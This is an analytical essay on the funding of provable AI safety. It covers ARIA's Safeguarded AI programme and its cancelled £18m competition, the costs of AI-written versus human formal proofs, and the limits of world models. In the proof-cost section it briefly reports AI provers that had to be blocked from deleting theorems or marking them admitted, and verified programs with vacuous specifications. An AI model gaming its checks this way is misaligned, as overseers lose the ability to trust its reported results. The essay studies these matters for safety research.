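Whether infrastructure revenue is reinvested in safety research depends on who controls the surplus. ARIA barred for-profit companies from the £18m grant because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. It also asked grant applicants how their legal structure would stop profit incentives from compromising the mission, and how they would prevent a spin-off or exclusive licence from diverting the technology from that mission. The application teams, however, could be startups or large companies, and ARIA asked them for a non-commercial licence to use their data in research elsewhere in the programme. A grid-software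 company could share its data on those terms and still spend all of its profits on better grid software.

The programme's design gives some support to the third premise, that paid work helps unpaid work. ARIA wanted application teams to write sets of test problems, from simple to complex, that the other teams would use as benchmarks for general-purpose tools. A proof checker made faster for use on a grid should also be faster for use on a medical device. But a grid operator has no use for a specification of harm in an open-ended setting, such as a home with a general-purpose robot. A developer would have to pay for that research out of its surplus, and would need a reason to fund it instead of another product.

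## What happened when money was offered?

In June 2025, ARIA opened a competition to give one organisation £18m to do the machine-learning research for guaranteed-safe AI. It called off the competition a few months later without choosing a winner. This is surprising if a lack of money is holding the field back. Either the money had no good use, or ARIA found a better one. Which explanation is right depends partly on how much money the field already had.

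### The funding so far

ARIA's £59m is the best-documented funding for provable AI safety. It was originally meant for open-source tools, a machine-learning organisation and infrastructure applications. ARIA still cited the same total in late 2026, after changing most of its plans for spending it.

The work on tools began with theory. ARIA lists 22 projects, mostly at universities, to define the mathematical languages that the tools would use. Seven had closed by August 2026. Funds for Companies' *ARIA Funding Call for Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom)* put the initial budget for the first phase of work on applications at £5.4m. Nine teams were working on that phase by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also wanted software developers to turn the theory into working tools. Innovate UK Business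 Connect's *ARIA*, a February 2025 notice to applicants, gave a budget of £14.2m for an expected three to six teams.

ARIA then issued three more calls. In April 2025, it offered £1m in planning grants to teams that might found the machine-learning organisation, and in June it opened the £18m competition itself. In May 2026, it offered £20m for verified cybersecurity software.

Two other British programmes could be mistaken for funding dedicated to provable safety. The government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had £27m for about 60 projects by February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and ARIA. It funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, by any method. Some of this may overlap with provable safety, since one grant went to a project at LawZero,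 a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's *Funding* lists £49.8m for a separate programme, Scaling Trust, which mainly aims to let AI agents deal securely with one another but also funds some research on provable guarantees.

| Date | Funder and purpose | Amount | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARIA, theory | Not itemised | Provable AI safety | 22 projects |
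| 2024 | ARIA, first phase of applications | £5.4m | Provable AI safety | Nine teams |
| February 2025 | ARIA, software tools | £14.2m | Provable AI safety | Three to six teams expected |
| April 2025 | ARIA, planning grants | £1m | Provable AI safety | "A handful" of teams |
| June 2025 | ARIA, machine-learning organisation | £18m | Provable AI safety | No award; money moved to tools |
| February 2026 | AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | £27m | AI safety at large | About 60 projects |
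| May 2026 | ARIA, cybersecurity | £20m | Formal methods for software | No winners named by late 2026 |
| Open in late 2026 | ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | Security between AI agents | Still taking proposals |

The ARIA figures are budgets for calls, not records of spending. The five budgets within the £59m programme total £58.6m, which leaves £0.4m, far too little for 22 theory projects and for research on how the public should decide which risks are acceptable. ARIA probably awarded less than it advertised in some calls, or paid for some of this work out of the £18m it moved.

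### Was it already enough?

Private donations are harder to quantify, but a public exchange in early 2025 gives some idea of how donors saw the field. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic, had called formal verification overrated as a route to AI safety in a short talk. Quinn Dougherty, a researcher who writes regularly about guaranteed-safe AI, asked how it could be overrated when most funders were ignoring it.

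By Dougherty's account, Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest donors to AI safety, was not interested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was not taking part either, even though some people who had written the field's main position papers were involved in its grant-making. That left ARIA and a group of organisations around the Future of Life Institute as funders. The institute had received a large donation from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. AI companies were also working on automated proof, but Dougherty thought their aim was to show off or improve their products.

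He asked whether Hatfield-Dodds thought funding was already too high or only feared that it would grow. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he had no strong opinion on the total. He had been speaking mainly to academics who were thinking of moving into AI safety, and he meant that the claims in papers such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* often seemed unrealistic. He preferred funding projects that extend existing engineering practice, which he thought were much more likely to produce useful results than projects that try to build a new paradigm.

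Neither argued that money was the main limit. Dougherty thought the field could spend more but should not complain about what it had. The lack of donors, like any low spending, is ambiguous evidence, but Hatfield-Dodds gave a reason for caution about the more ambitious projects. A few months later, ARIA advertised the £18m award for one of these projects.

### An £18m competition with no winner

The winner would have taken a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and trained versions of it for different jobs. ARIA wanted one version to help experts turn their knowledge into a world model and a specification. Another would draw correct conclusions from the world model, since calculating them exactly can be too slow when that model is large. A third would verify whether a proposed action was safe, for example by guiding the search for a proof. The winner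 would also have trained the controllers, each with a more cautious backup that took over whenever verification failed.

Other teams would have depended on this organisation. Under ARIA's timetable, it was to approve the requirements for the software tools in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in late summer 2027.

ARIA tried to attract good bids. The planning grants were meant to pay one or two people in each of up to five teams to work full-time on a full proposal for three and a half months. Teams that missed the deadline could still submit an outline until mid-August and discuss it with ARIA's staff, but without funding.

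But the conditions were demanding. ARIA required a UK non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to make sure decisions about the technology served humanity. Universities could not host the work directly but could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Proposals had to be 30 to 50 pages long, and bidders needed the £3.6m in outside commitments. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if it was not confident enough in any of the teams.

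In the application, ARIA asked bidders to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do on each of their technical objectives, and to predict how performance would improve over two years given both their own work and general progress in AI. Anyone who answered carefully would have had to consider how much of the improvement would happen without the £18m.

Bids were due on 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained what happened in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that they would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised they could do this so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

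His reason was that frontier AI was improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. Every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, supported that impression. He now expected many of the capabilities the organisation was meant to develop to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than before.

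Dalrymple did not say the bids were bad. He made his forecast when applications were about to close, and ARIA had not planned to review full proposals until late October. He may have known what the teams with planning grants intended to submit, but the reason he gave would also have applied to an excellent team.

The award was to run for 24 months. Suppose, to use invented dates, that the winner would have produced a good assistant for writing world models after 18 months. If ordinary frontier models could do the same job after 12 months, that part of the award would have bought nothing. If they needed 36 months, it would have bought a head start of 18 months. Faster progress at AI companies would also have helped the winner, because it would have been building on their models, so the size of the head start depends on whether the winner's assistant or the ordinary models gained more.

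The argument is more convincing for some of the organisation's jobs than for others. AI companies have obvious commercial reasons to build models that write code and find proofs, but much less reason to train a backup controller for a power grid. Dalrymple said "many" of the capabilities would arrive by default, but did not explain who would supply the rest.

### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA moved the £18m to the tools. Dalrymple wanted them to cover software, hardware, systems of several AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge, as well as the control of physical systems. He also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their next models, which would make those models better at proving things with the tools, at the companies' expense.

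Ammann set out the new plan in her May 2026 thesis. The extra money was meant to widen the scope of the tools and speed up their delivery. One aim is a shared database where many AI agents can work on the same proof at once. It would accept a theorem only if its proof passes verification. By May 2026 the work on tools was fully funded, while ARIA still had money to allocate for applications.

The plans for applications had changed too. ARIA had originally planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and to have deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. Instead, it cancelled the second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, let the existing projects finish and said it might extend a few of them. One project, run by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes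 and begun working with industrial partners. The applications work was the part of the programme closest to the bootstrap strategy, and it lost its next round of public money before anyone could see whether customers would pay.

ARIA did not claim that these projects had failed. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but it concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Ammann adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. More money for grid applications would not have changed either judgement.

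Cybersecurity seemed more urgent. In its May 2026 call, ARIA noted that one AI model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build security software and prove its key properties. A "red team", with a budget of £2m to £3m, would try to break what they built. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, a week of attacks, and a week to review the results and choose the next target.

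Verified software, which ARIA had left out of its 2024 call, was now the programme's main application. This change fits Hatfield-Dodds's preference for extending existing practice, although ARIA made it for other reasons.

Infrastructure operators could still be customers for a different product. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections now run over the internet instead of dedicated wires. A grid operator might well pay for such a firewall, but its developer can specify the permitted network traffic without modelling how the grid responds to a dispatch order. Firewall sales would therefore pay for less of the world-modelling research than sales of verified dispatch would.

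ARIA had not publicly named any winners of the £20m by late 2026. It had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 31 July and start projects on 1 September. On its programme page, ARIA still said it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it was accepting further proposals from blue teams. A later notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, also titled *ARIA*, gave 31 October as the next cut-off and mentioned funding only for blue teams, so ARIA may already have chosen its red team.

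ARIA said in May that it would keep accepting blue-team proposals until around the end of the year, whatever happened in the first round, so the open call doesn't show that it had more money than good proposals. The number of teams it eventually funds will be better evidence. Six average-sized blue teams and a red team would cost about £20.5m, slightly more than the whole budget. Three of the smallest blue teams and the cheapest red team would cost £9.5m, leaving more than half the budget unspent.

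### Did the money lack a good use?

Something other than a lack of money probably kept the machine-learning organisation from being funded. ARIA had set aside £18m and paid teams to prepare proposals, yet Dalrymple still expected to choose none of them. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records spending of £152.3m against an authorised limit of £183.9m, a gap larger than the entire award. This underspend is weak evidence of a shortage of good projects, because ARIA does not try to spend up to its limit and adjusts funding as results come in. But it makes it unlikely that ARIA cancelled the competition to save money.

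However, ARIA kept the £18m in the same programme. If the teams building tools could use it well, moving the money was the right decision, and the field still had productive work that more money could buy. In that case, as in the example of the toy funder with £10m for proofs, the shadow price of money had fallen close to zero for specialised machine learning but was still positive for tools.

However, ARIA expanded what the tools were supposed to do at the same time as it expanded their budget, so the larger budget does not show that the original task was short of money. It would be stronger evidence if the extra money brought forward the tools ARIA had already planned. Under the 2025 timetable, a full definition of the modelling language was due in September 2026 and the working software about a year later, so it is too early to say much about the effect on output.

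The quality of the unfunded bids would be the best guide to the value of additional funding, but it is not public. Dalrymple did not say how many bids ARIA had received or expected, and because ARIA stopped the competition early, outsiders can't tell whether a good team missed out.

The Alignment Project, by contrast, drew more than 800 applicants for its 60 grants, so about one in thirteen succeeded (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). AI safety researchers in general clearly wanted more money, although it's hard to know how many of the rejected proposals deserved it. The grants were also much smaller than ARIA's £18m award, averaging £450,000. An existing research group can use a grant of that size, whereas ARIA's winner would have had to set up an institution. There could therefore be many good applicants for small grants but very few for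 ARIA's award, and qualified teams may have been scarcer than money.

ARIA demanded £3.6m from other sources, which makes the result harder to interpret. Dougherty could name hardly any other funders of guaranteed-safe AI. If a capable team dropped out because it could not find the £3.6m, a lack of money held it back even though £18m was on offer.

ARIA's total budget did not change in 2025, so it can't explain why Dalrymple's estimate of what a dedicated team could add fell so sharply. The estimate fell because of frontier models, which private companies had paid to develop for their own reasons. The field's own funding therefore seems unlikely to have been the binding constraint on capabilities that those companies want anyway, such as writing code and finding proofs at ever lower cost.

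ARIA's turn to cybersecurity also looks like a workaround, but for a shortage of models and specifications rather than money. A purely digital attack has to reach its target as bits sent over a connection, so ARIA argues that people can, in principle, describe every way in. Nobody can do that for a household, or for a power line in a heatwave. Researchers who lack good world models have reason to move towards problems that require less modelling of the physical world. However, ARIA attributed the move to the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback from software, and it expects some specifications to be hard to write even in cybersecurity. For example, manufacturers usually describe how a processor should behave only in prose that runs to hundreds of pages and contains ambiguities.

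Comparing cheap projects with expensive ones is less informative. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, while the large organisation never started even though £18m was available for it. Had that money not been available, this pattern would have suggested that funding was scarce.

The evidence fits a change in ARIA's priorities better than a field with nothing left to buy. It still counts against the idea that a lack of money was what kept the field from having a machine-learning organisation. It also suggests a risk for the bootstrap strategy. ARIA abandoned the £18m competition around its deadline, which was less than four months after the opening, and winning an infrastructure customer could easily take longer than that. A company that had planned to spend its grid revenue on specialised AI models would, like ARIA, have had to find something else worth buying.

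## Which parts of the work can money buy?

Dalrymple expected frontier models to supply many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to fund. Proof-writing is the easiest of these to check, because people have paid for machine-checked proofs of software for decades and have published the costs.

### When people wrote the proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. In 2009, its developers published a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification says they should. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years and thinks a repeat would take less than ten.

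*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes two person-years to designing and writing the kernel, 11 to proving it correct and nine to improving the proof tools. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost $2.2m, or about $253 per line of C. Including the work on tools raises that to $460. Trustworthy Systems quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding conventional security certification, which gives less assurance.

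Most of that money paid for expert labour. Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team, writing as microkerneldude, explains in the blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that people had written almost all of the proof by hand, at more than 20 lines of proof per line of C. He saw two ways to cut the cost: reducing the lines of proof needed per line of code and generating the proofs automatically.

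The price also depends on how hard the specification is to write. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years, although its code and proof together run to 42,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is partly because a compiler's correctness is easy to state, since the compiled program must behave like the source program. The correctness of a microkernel takes longer to state.

The best evidence that such proofs are worth buying comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA first gave a Red Team of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The team took control of a commercial quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved that it had no memory errors and would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.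 The Red Team then had another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer to separate the critical software from an unverified camera application running on Linux. Boeing engineers did something similar on a helicopter large enough to carry pilots. This time the Red Team started with full control of the Linux side. It destroyed the camera application during a flight but couldn't get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight controls.

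Later versions of both aircraft had a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the vehicle out of its permitted area. This is close to what a gatekeeper does. However, HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks from its scope. The geofence also needs only a position and a boundary, a far simpler world model than a power grid requires.

### Why computing power can replace some of the labour

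Anyone can now buy attempts at a proof from an AI company. A small trusted program checks every proof, so a wrong one wastes only computing time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 10%, thirty attempts give a 96% chance of a valid proof. Thirty AI-written medical diagnoses would be much less useful, because no program could reliably pick out the right one.

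Real attempts are not independent, since an AI may repeat the same mistake, and no number of attempts will prove a false theorem. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel therefore gave the AI the checker's error message after each failure, along with whatever remained to be proved. They worked on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Its proofs can take an expert days. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 theorems and asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to write new ones.

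It proved all of them in about 380 hours of model time, 79% on the first attempt. The hardest theorem took 28 of the 30 permitted retries. The software around the checker had to block shortcuts, such as deleting a theorem or marking it as admitted without proof.

Human experts had already written every definition and theorem statement. The original proofs were also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, the model's proofs differed from the originals. The model also proved 72 theorems that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof language, although Iris already contained proofs of much the same mathematics.

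### What AI has verified so far

AI models' success rates on small verified programs have risen quickly but depend heavily on the programming language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, and AI models had to write programs that met them and prove that they did. Most tasks involved a single function. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to automatic solvers, but 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

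Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older set of Dafny problems rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share solved by at least one of the models tested, and that the best single model solved about 89%. A buyer could reach the higher figure by paying for several models, since the checker would identify any valid proof.

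Older and larger systems are harder for AI provers. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes one that proved 341 of 660 important theorems from seL4, or 52%. The figure in an earlier study was 27%, but for a different selection of theorems. According to *PROMISE* (2026), success falls sharply when proofs are large and depend on one another. Kan and colleagues' complete success on Iris suggests that stronger models can overcome some of this difficulty, at least when the surrounding library is well organized.

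A program that passes the verifier may still be of little use. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of one system's programs on a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy competition problems. After these were translated into Python, only 32 passed the original tests, 39 were too slow and four ran out of memory.

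According to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), OpenAI took 17 hours to verify a 166-page mathematical proof in Lean, work that would have taken people an estimated 132,800 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and the comparison leaves out OpenAI's computing bill.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems spent an average of $68 per problem on a university mathematics competition and $975 per problem at research level. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of verifying software. A mathematician can prove a theorem once and leave it alone, but many of the roughly 70,000 separate goals in the seL4 proof change whenever somebody revises the code or the specification. Counting every version, the project's history contains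 about 140,000 goals.

### The cost per line, again

Xu and colleagues use those counts to estimate what an AI-written proof of seL4 would cost. They assume $12.60 per goal, the average reported for another AI prover across several benchmarks. The table converts their estimate into a cost per line and compares it with the cost of human labour.

| What the figure covers | Total | Per line of C |
|---|---|---|
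| Human proof of seL4, 11 person-years | $2.2m | $253 |
| Human proof plus tools, 20 person-years | $4.0m | $460 |
| AI proof, 70,000 final goals | $0.88m | $101 |
| AI proof, all 140,000 goals | $1.76m | $203 |

The 11 person-years included false starts and revisions, so the fairest comparison is probably between $253 and $203, a saving of only a fifth. The AI figure is also a calculation, since nobody has redone seL4 this way. It includes charges for using the models but not the cost of paying people to write the specification, break the proof into goals and review changes. Xu and colleagues add that seL4 is an academic project and that industrial software could cost far more.

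The estimate also assumes that the AI proves everything. If it proves only a share s of the goals and experts prove the rest at the old price, the cost per line is the AI bill plus (1 − s) × $253. At the 52% success rate on seL4 theorems, the experts would add $122, for a total of $223 to $325. That could be more than the $253 for experts alone, and the theorems left to them would probably be harder than average.

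But prices are falling. Xu and colleagues' own system edits the proof as a tree of goals instead of as text. On problems that both systems solved, it cost between a fifth and a half as much as Amazon's prover. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports a further saving from choosing at each step which goal is most worth spending money on. Its method solved every problem in two of five benchmarks and cost up to 31% less than the strongest alternative. At a quarter of the assumed price, the AI bill for seL4 would be $25 to $51 per line.

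Verifying production code can still take an AI a lot of work. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify parts of a widely used compression library. The proof for one 338-line function ran to 183,268 lines, or 542 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from macros, which expand the function to 1,934 lines before verification.

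The agents worked in 1,595 sessions over 70 days. Shlyakhtun and colleagues give no total cost, but we can estimate a break-even price. At seL4's $253 per line, human proof of the function would cost about $85,500. AI would be cheaper if each session cost less than $54, even if every session had gone on this one function. That price excludes the work of the people who wrote and reviewed the models and specifications. One engineer employed for those 70 days would add about $38,000, or $113 per line. The result is also weaker than seL4's in some respects, such as not proving that the function ever finishes.

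In other projects, AI saves people time. Lean (2026), a presentation by the proof language's developers, reports that Ilya Sergey verified a safety check for the programming language Move in 27 working days with Claude's help. The work was estimated to take five to six months without AI, so he was about four or five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour, with an expert acting as the AI's project manager.

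### Do cheap proofs make funding less important?

If proofs become nearly free, the field may need less money, depending on whether it can buy more models and specifications. Suppose the earlier funder with £10m finds none for sale beyond the first 30. Cutting the cost of a proof from £100,000 to £10,000 then means that extra money stops helping after £300,000, when all 30 systems are finished, instead of after £3m.

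The conclusion reverses if money can buy specifications. Suppose each additional model and specification costs £400,000. With proofs at £100,000 each, the funder's first £10m pays for 44 verified systems and a second £10m adds 20. With proofs at £10,000 each, the first £10m pays for 53 systems and the second adds 25. Each additional system costs £410,000 instead of £500,000, so money spent on models and specifications achieves more.

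This effect has a limit. Once proofs cost £10,000, the model and specification account for 98% of the price of each new system, so making proofs free would save only the remaining 2%. Any large saving after that has to come from cheaper models and specifications.

Making proofs easier to produce might help with that too. Trying to prove something is a good way to find out that it is false or badly stated. Proving the upper layer of seL4 led its developers to make about 300 changes to the specification, many of them to correct mistakes. People have a reason to put up with a mediocre specification when changing it means months of expert work, but they could revise it more often if an AI could redo the proofs overnight. In the liblzma project, an agent that found a goal unprovable had to explain why and propose a correction, which a person then accepted or rejected.

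Cheap proofs help the bootstrap strategy by reducing the cost of supplying a verified controller, but they reduce that cost for every competitor too. A company that sold mainly proofs would probably have to lower its prices, while one that owned a good model of its customers' grids would have something scarcer to sell.

### What still costs money

Checking large proofs requires expensive machines, even though the checking program is small. In the liblzma project, checking a single file could take hours and 20 GB of memory, and the team used a computer with 128 processor cores and 1 TB of memory. Agents later rewrote the finished proofs, and most of the files they worked on became at least 30% faster to check. The team also had to build software that let agents resume from the last checked step and work on separate goals at the same time.

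ARIA is paying for more general infrastructure. In the thesis, Ammann points out that today's proof software is designed for human users, and that AI agents may produce proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Ammann proposes storing models, specifications and proofs as linked mathematical objects instead of text files. When an agent changed one fact, the system would recheck only what depended on it. Each agent would work on its own copy, and if two agents' changes conflicted, the system would identify the constraint they violated. All customers could use this infrastructure, but most would have no reason to pay for it on their own.

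Maintenance is one of the biggest costs of formal proofs, according to the software consultancy Tweag (2026), because a small change to a data type can break many of them. AI is well suited to repairing broken proofs, but an operator who changes equipment or software every month would have to keep paying for repairs.

Making verified software fast also costs money. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers speed up software by adding special routes for common cases, and each route needs its own proof. The seL4 team did this for messages between programs and cut the time to 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified competitor. The slow programs in *AxDafny* would need similar work before anyone could sell them.

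Someone also has to pay for the software that a proof depends on. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an outside test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to an explanation quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs had assumed was correct.

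Human review may be the hardest part of this work to reduce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote specifications for three existing codebases and proved more than 1,200 theorems about them with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But someone who understands the software still has to decide which of the theorems matter to a user.

Even the search for a proof may remain expensive for the physical systems that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to control. According to Ammann's thesis, there may be no tractable way to find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network to produce a neural certificate. For stability, this can be a function that behaves like energy in a system with friction. If the function falls at every step until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid must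 settle there. Money can buy the computing power to train the second network, but checking the certificate also requires equations for how the grid behaves, which the training doesn't provide.

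## Can money buy a good enough world model?

The equations that describe a grid are part of the world model, and no model of a real grid is exact. A safety proof can instead use a sound over-approximation, which is a model that includes everything the real system can do and usually some things it never does. If no outcome in the model is dangerous, then no real outcome is either.

A good enough world model is hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the research that could allow precise reasoning about an AI's effects, but calls them challenging to construct. Whether funding is the binding constraint depends partly on how much easier money can make this work.

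### How wide is too wide?

A sound model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. A grid operator with years of demand records can estimate a probability distribution for future demand. But the operator may be unable to estimate how likely it is that heat and ageing equipment have lowered a line's safe limit by a given amount. The model then gives a range of possible limits without probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst one.

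Suppose that northern demand in the earlier small-grid example follows a normal distribution with a mean of around 560 MW and a standard deviation of 30 MW. The line's safe limit is somewhere between 380 and 400 MW. If the AI orders 850 MW and the limit is 400 MW, the line overloads only when demand falls below 450 MW, which has a probability of about 0.01%. If the limit is 380 MW, the line overloads when demand falls below 470 MW, which has a probability of about 0.13%. The operator can promise only that the probability of an overload is at most about 0.13%. Nobody knows how likely each limit is, so the operator can't average the two probabilities.

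Wider ranges are safer to trust, but they also rule out more actions. To see how, fix the limit at 400 MW and describe demand by a range as well. The original specification only capped the flow, so suppose it now also requires at least 250 MW to reach the southern city. If northern demand is between L and U, the operator can prove an order of G megawatts safe when G − L ≤ 400 and G − U ≥ 250, or:

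250 + U ≤ G ≤ 400 + L.

No order meets both conditions if the range of demand is more than 150 MW wide.

| Assumed demand (MW) | Chance that real demand is in the range | Orders the operator can prove safe (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 550–570 | 26% | 820–950 |
| 520–600 | 82% | 850–920 |
| 500–620 | 95% | 870–900 |
| 485–635 | 99% | 885 only |
| 460–660 | 99.9% | None |

The narrowest range gives the AI the most freedom but is wrong roughly three-quarters of the time. The widest range is almost always right, but using it would make the gatekeeper block every order.

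Money can help here by buying better weather data and meters. If these halved the standard deviation to 15 MW, demand would fall between 500 and 620 MW more than 99.99% of the time, and the AI could still choose any order between 870 and 900 MW.

Bounds can also widen during the calculation, however good the measurements are. Interval arithmetic replaces each uncertain number with a range and works out the range of possible results. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always zero. The method treats the two appearances of x as separate unknowns, so it allows one to be 0 while the other is 1.

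These errors build up. Suppose a controller removes half of any deviation at each step, so that x becomes x − x/2. The true range halves each time, but the range computed with simple interval arithmetic grows by 50%. After ten steps, a range that began one unit wide is less than a thousandth of a unit wide, but the calculation gives almost 58 units, so the proof would fail even though the controller works.

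Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that better methods track which quantities move together, or split a range into pieces and check each one. With ten pieces, the answer for x − x shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. But splitting each of 20 variables into ten pieces would mean 10²⁰ cases, so a large model needs a better method, though extra computing power is worth buying for a small one.

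### Dickson's case against modelling the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of using formal verification for AI safety, thinks researchers won't be able to build good enough models for the most important threats. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only rough models of the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of its landing computer for every legal input, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

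A dangerous virus is harder to model than a landing. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

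Dickson argues more generally that even a buyer with no interest in AI risk would greatly value a proof that a drone can't crash. If such proofs were anywhere near practical, he would expect to see several already. Self-driving cars have attracted heavy investment but still come with no proof that they won't crash.

This suggests that ordinary commercial demand has not been enough to produce good world models, which counts against the bootstrap strategy. But past demand is weaker evidence about the future, because experts used to write almost every proof by hand, and a company that couldn't afford the proofs had little reason to pay for a formal model. Dickson expects cheaper proofs to make less difference than this implies, because AI has helped much more with proving than with modelling. He also doubts that AI as capable as a human expert would be enough, since human experts have already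 spent millions of hours on these problems.

### Ammann's reply

Nora Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees, and anything below 50 is safe, the proof doesn't need the exact temperature.

For the virus, she would replace the simulated body with the narrower question of whether it can enter human cells, which it must do to infect anyone. Scientists could check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair lets the virus in, modelling only a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If there were 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins (invented figures), this would take 150,000 small calculations, which a funder could pay for.

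The test would also block some useful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rules out some safe cases. More seriously, it covers only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a check on how viruses enter cells would miss that. Ammann acknowledges that her full proposal is too hard for current technology. Even the narrow check needs a way to show that two proteins will never interact in the dangerous way, and computing power alone won't provide one.

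Ammann also argues that a model can leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest part to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball. The team represented it with three extra springs, and the robot won some of its matches against people. But Ammann adds that nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber. A safety proof needs a limit on the worst error, whereas the robot could lose a point to a modelling error and keep playing.

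Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a learned world model is safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the execution of an action. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that safety engineers also need to know about causes. A model trained on driving records may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. But to certify a car, engineers need to know how its risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, including in conditions that the records don't cover.

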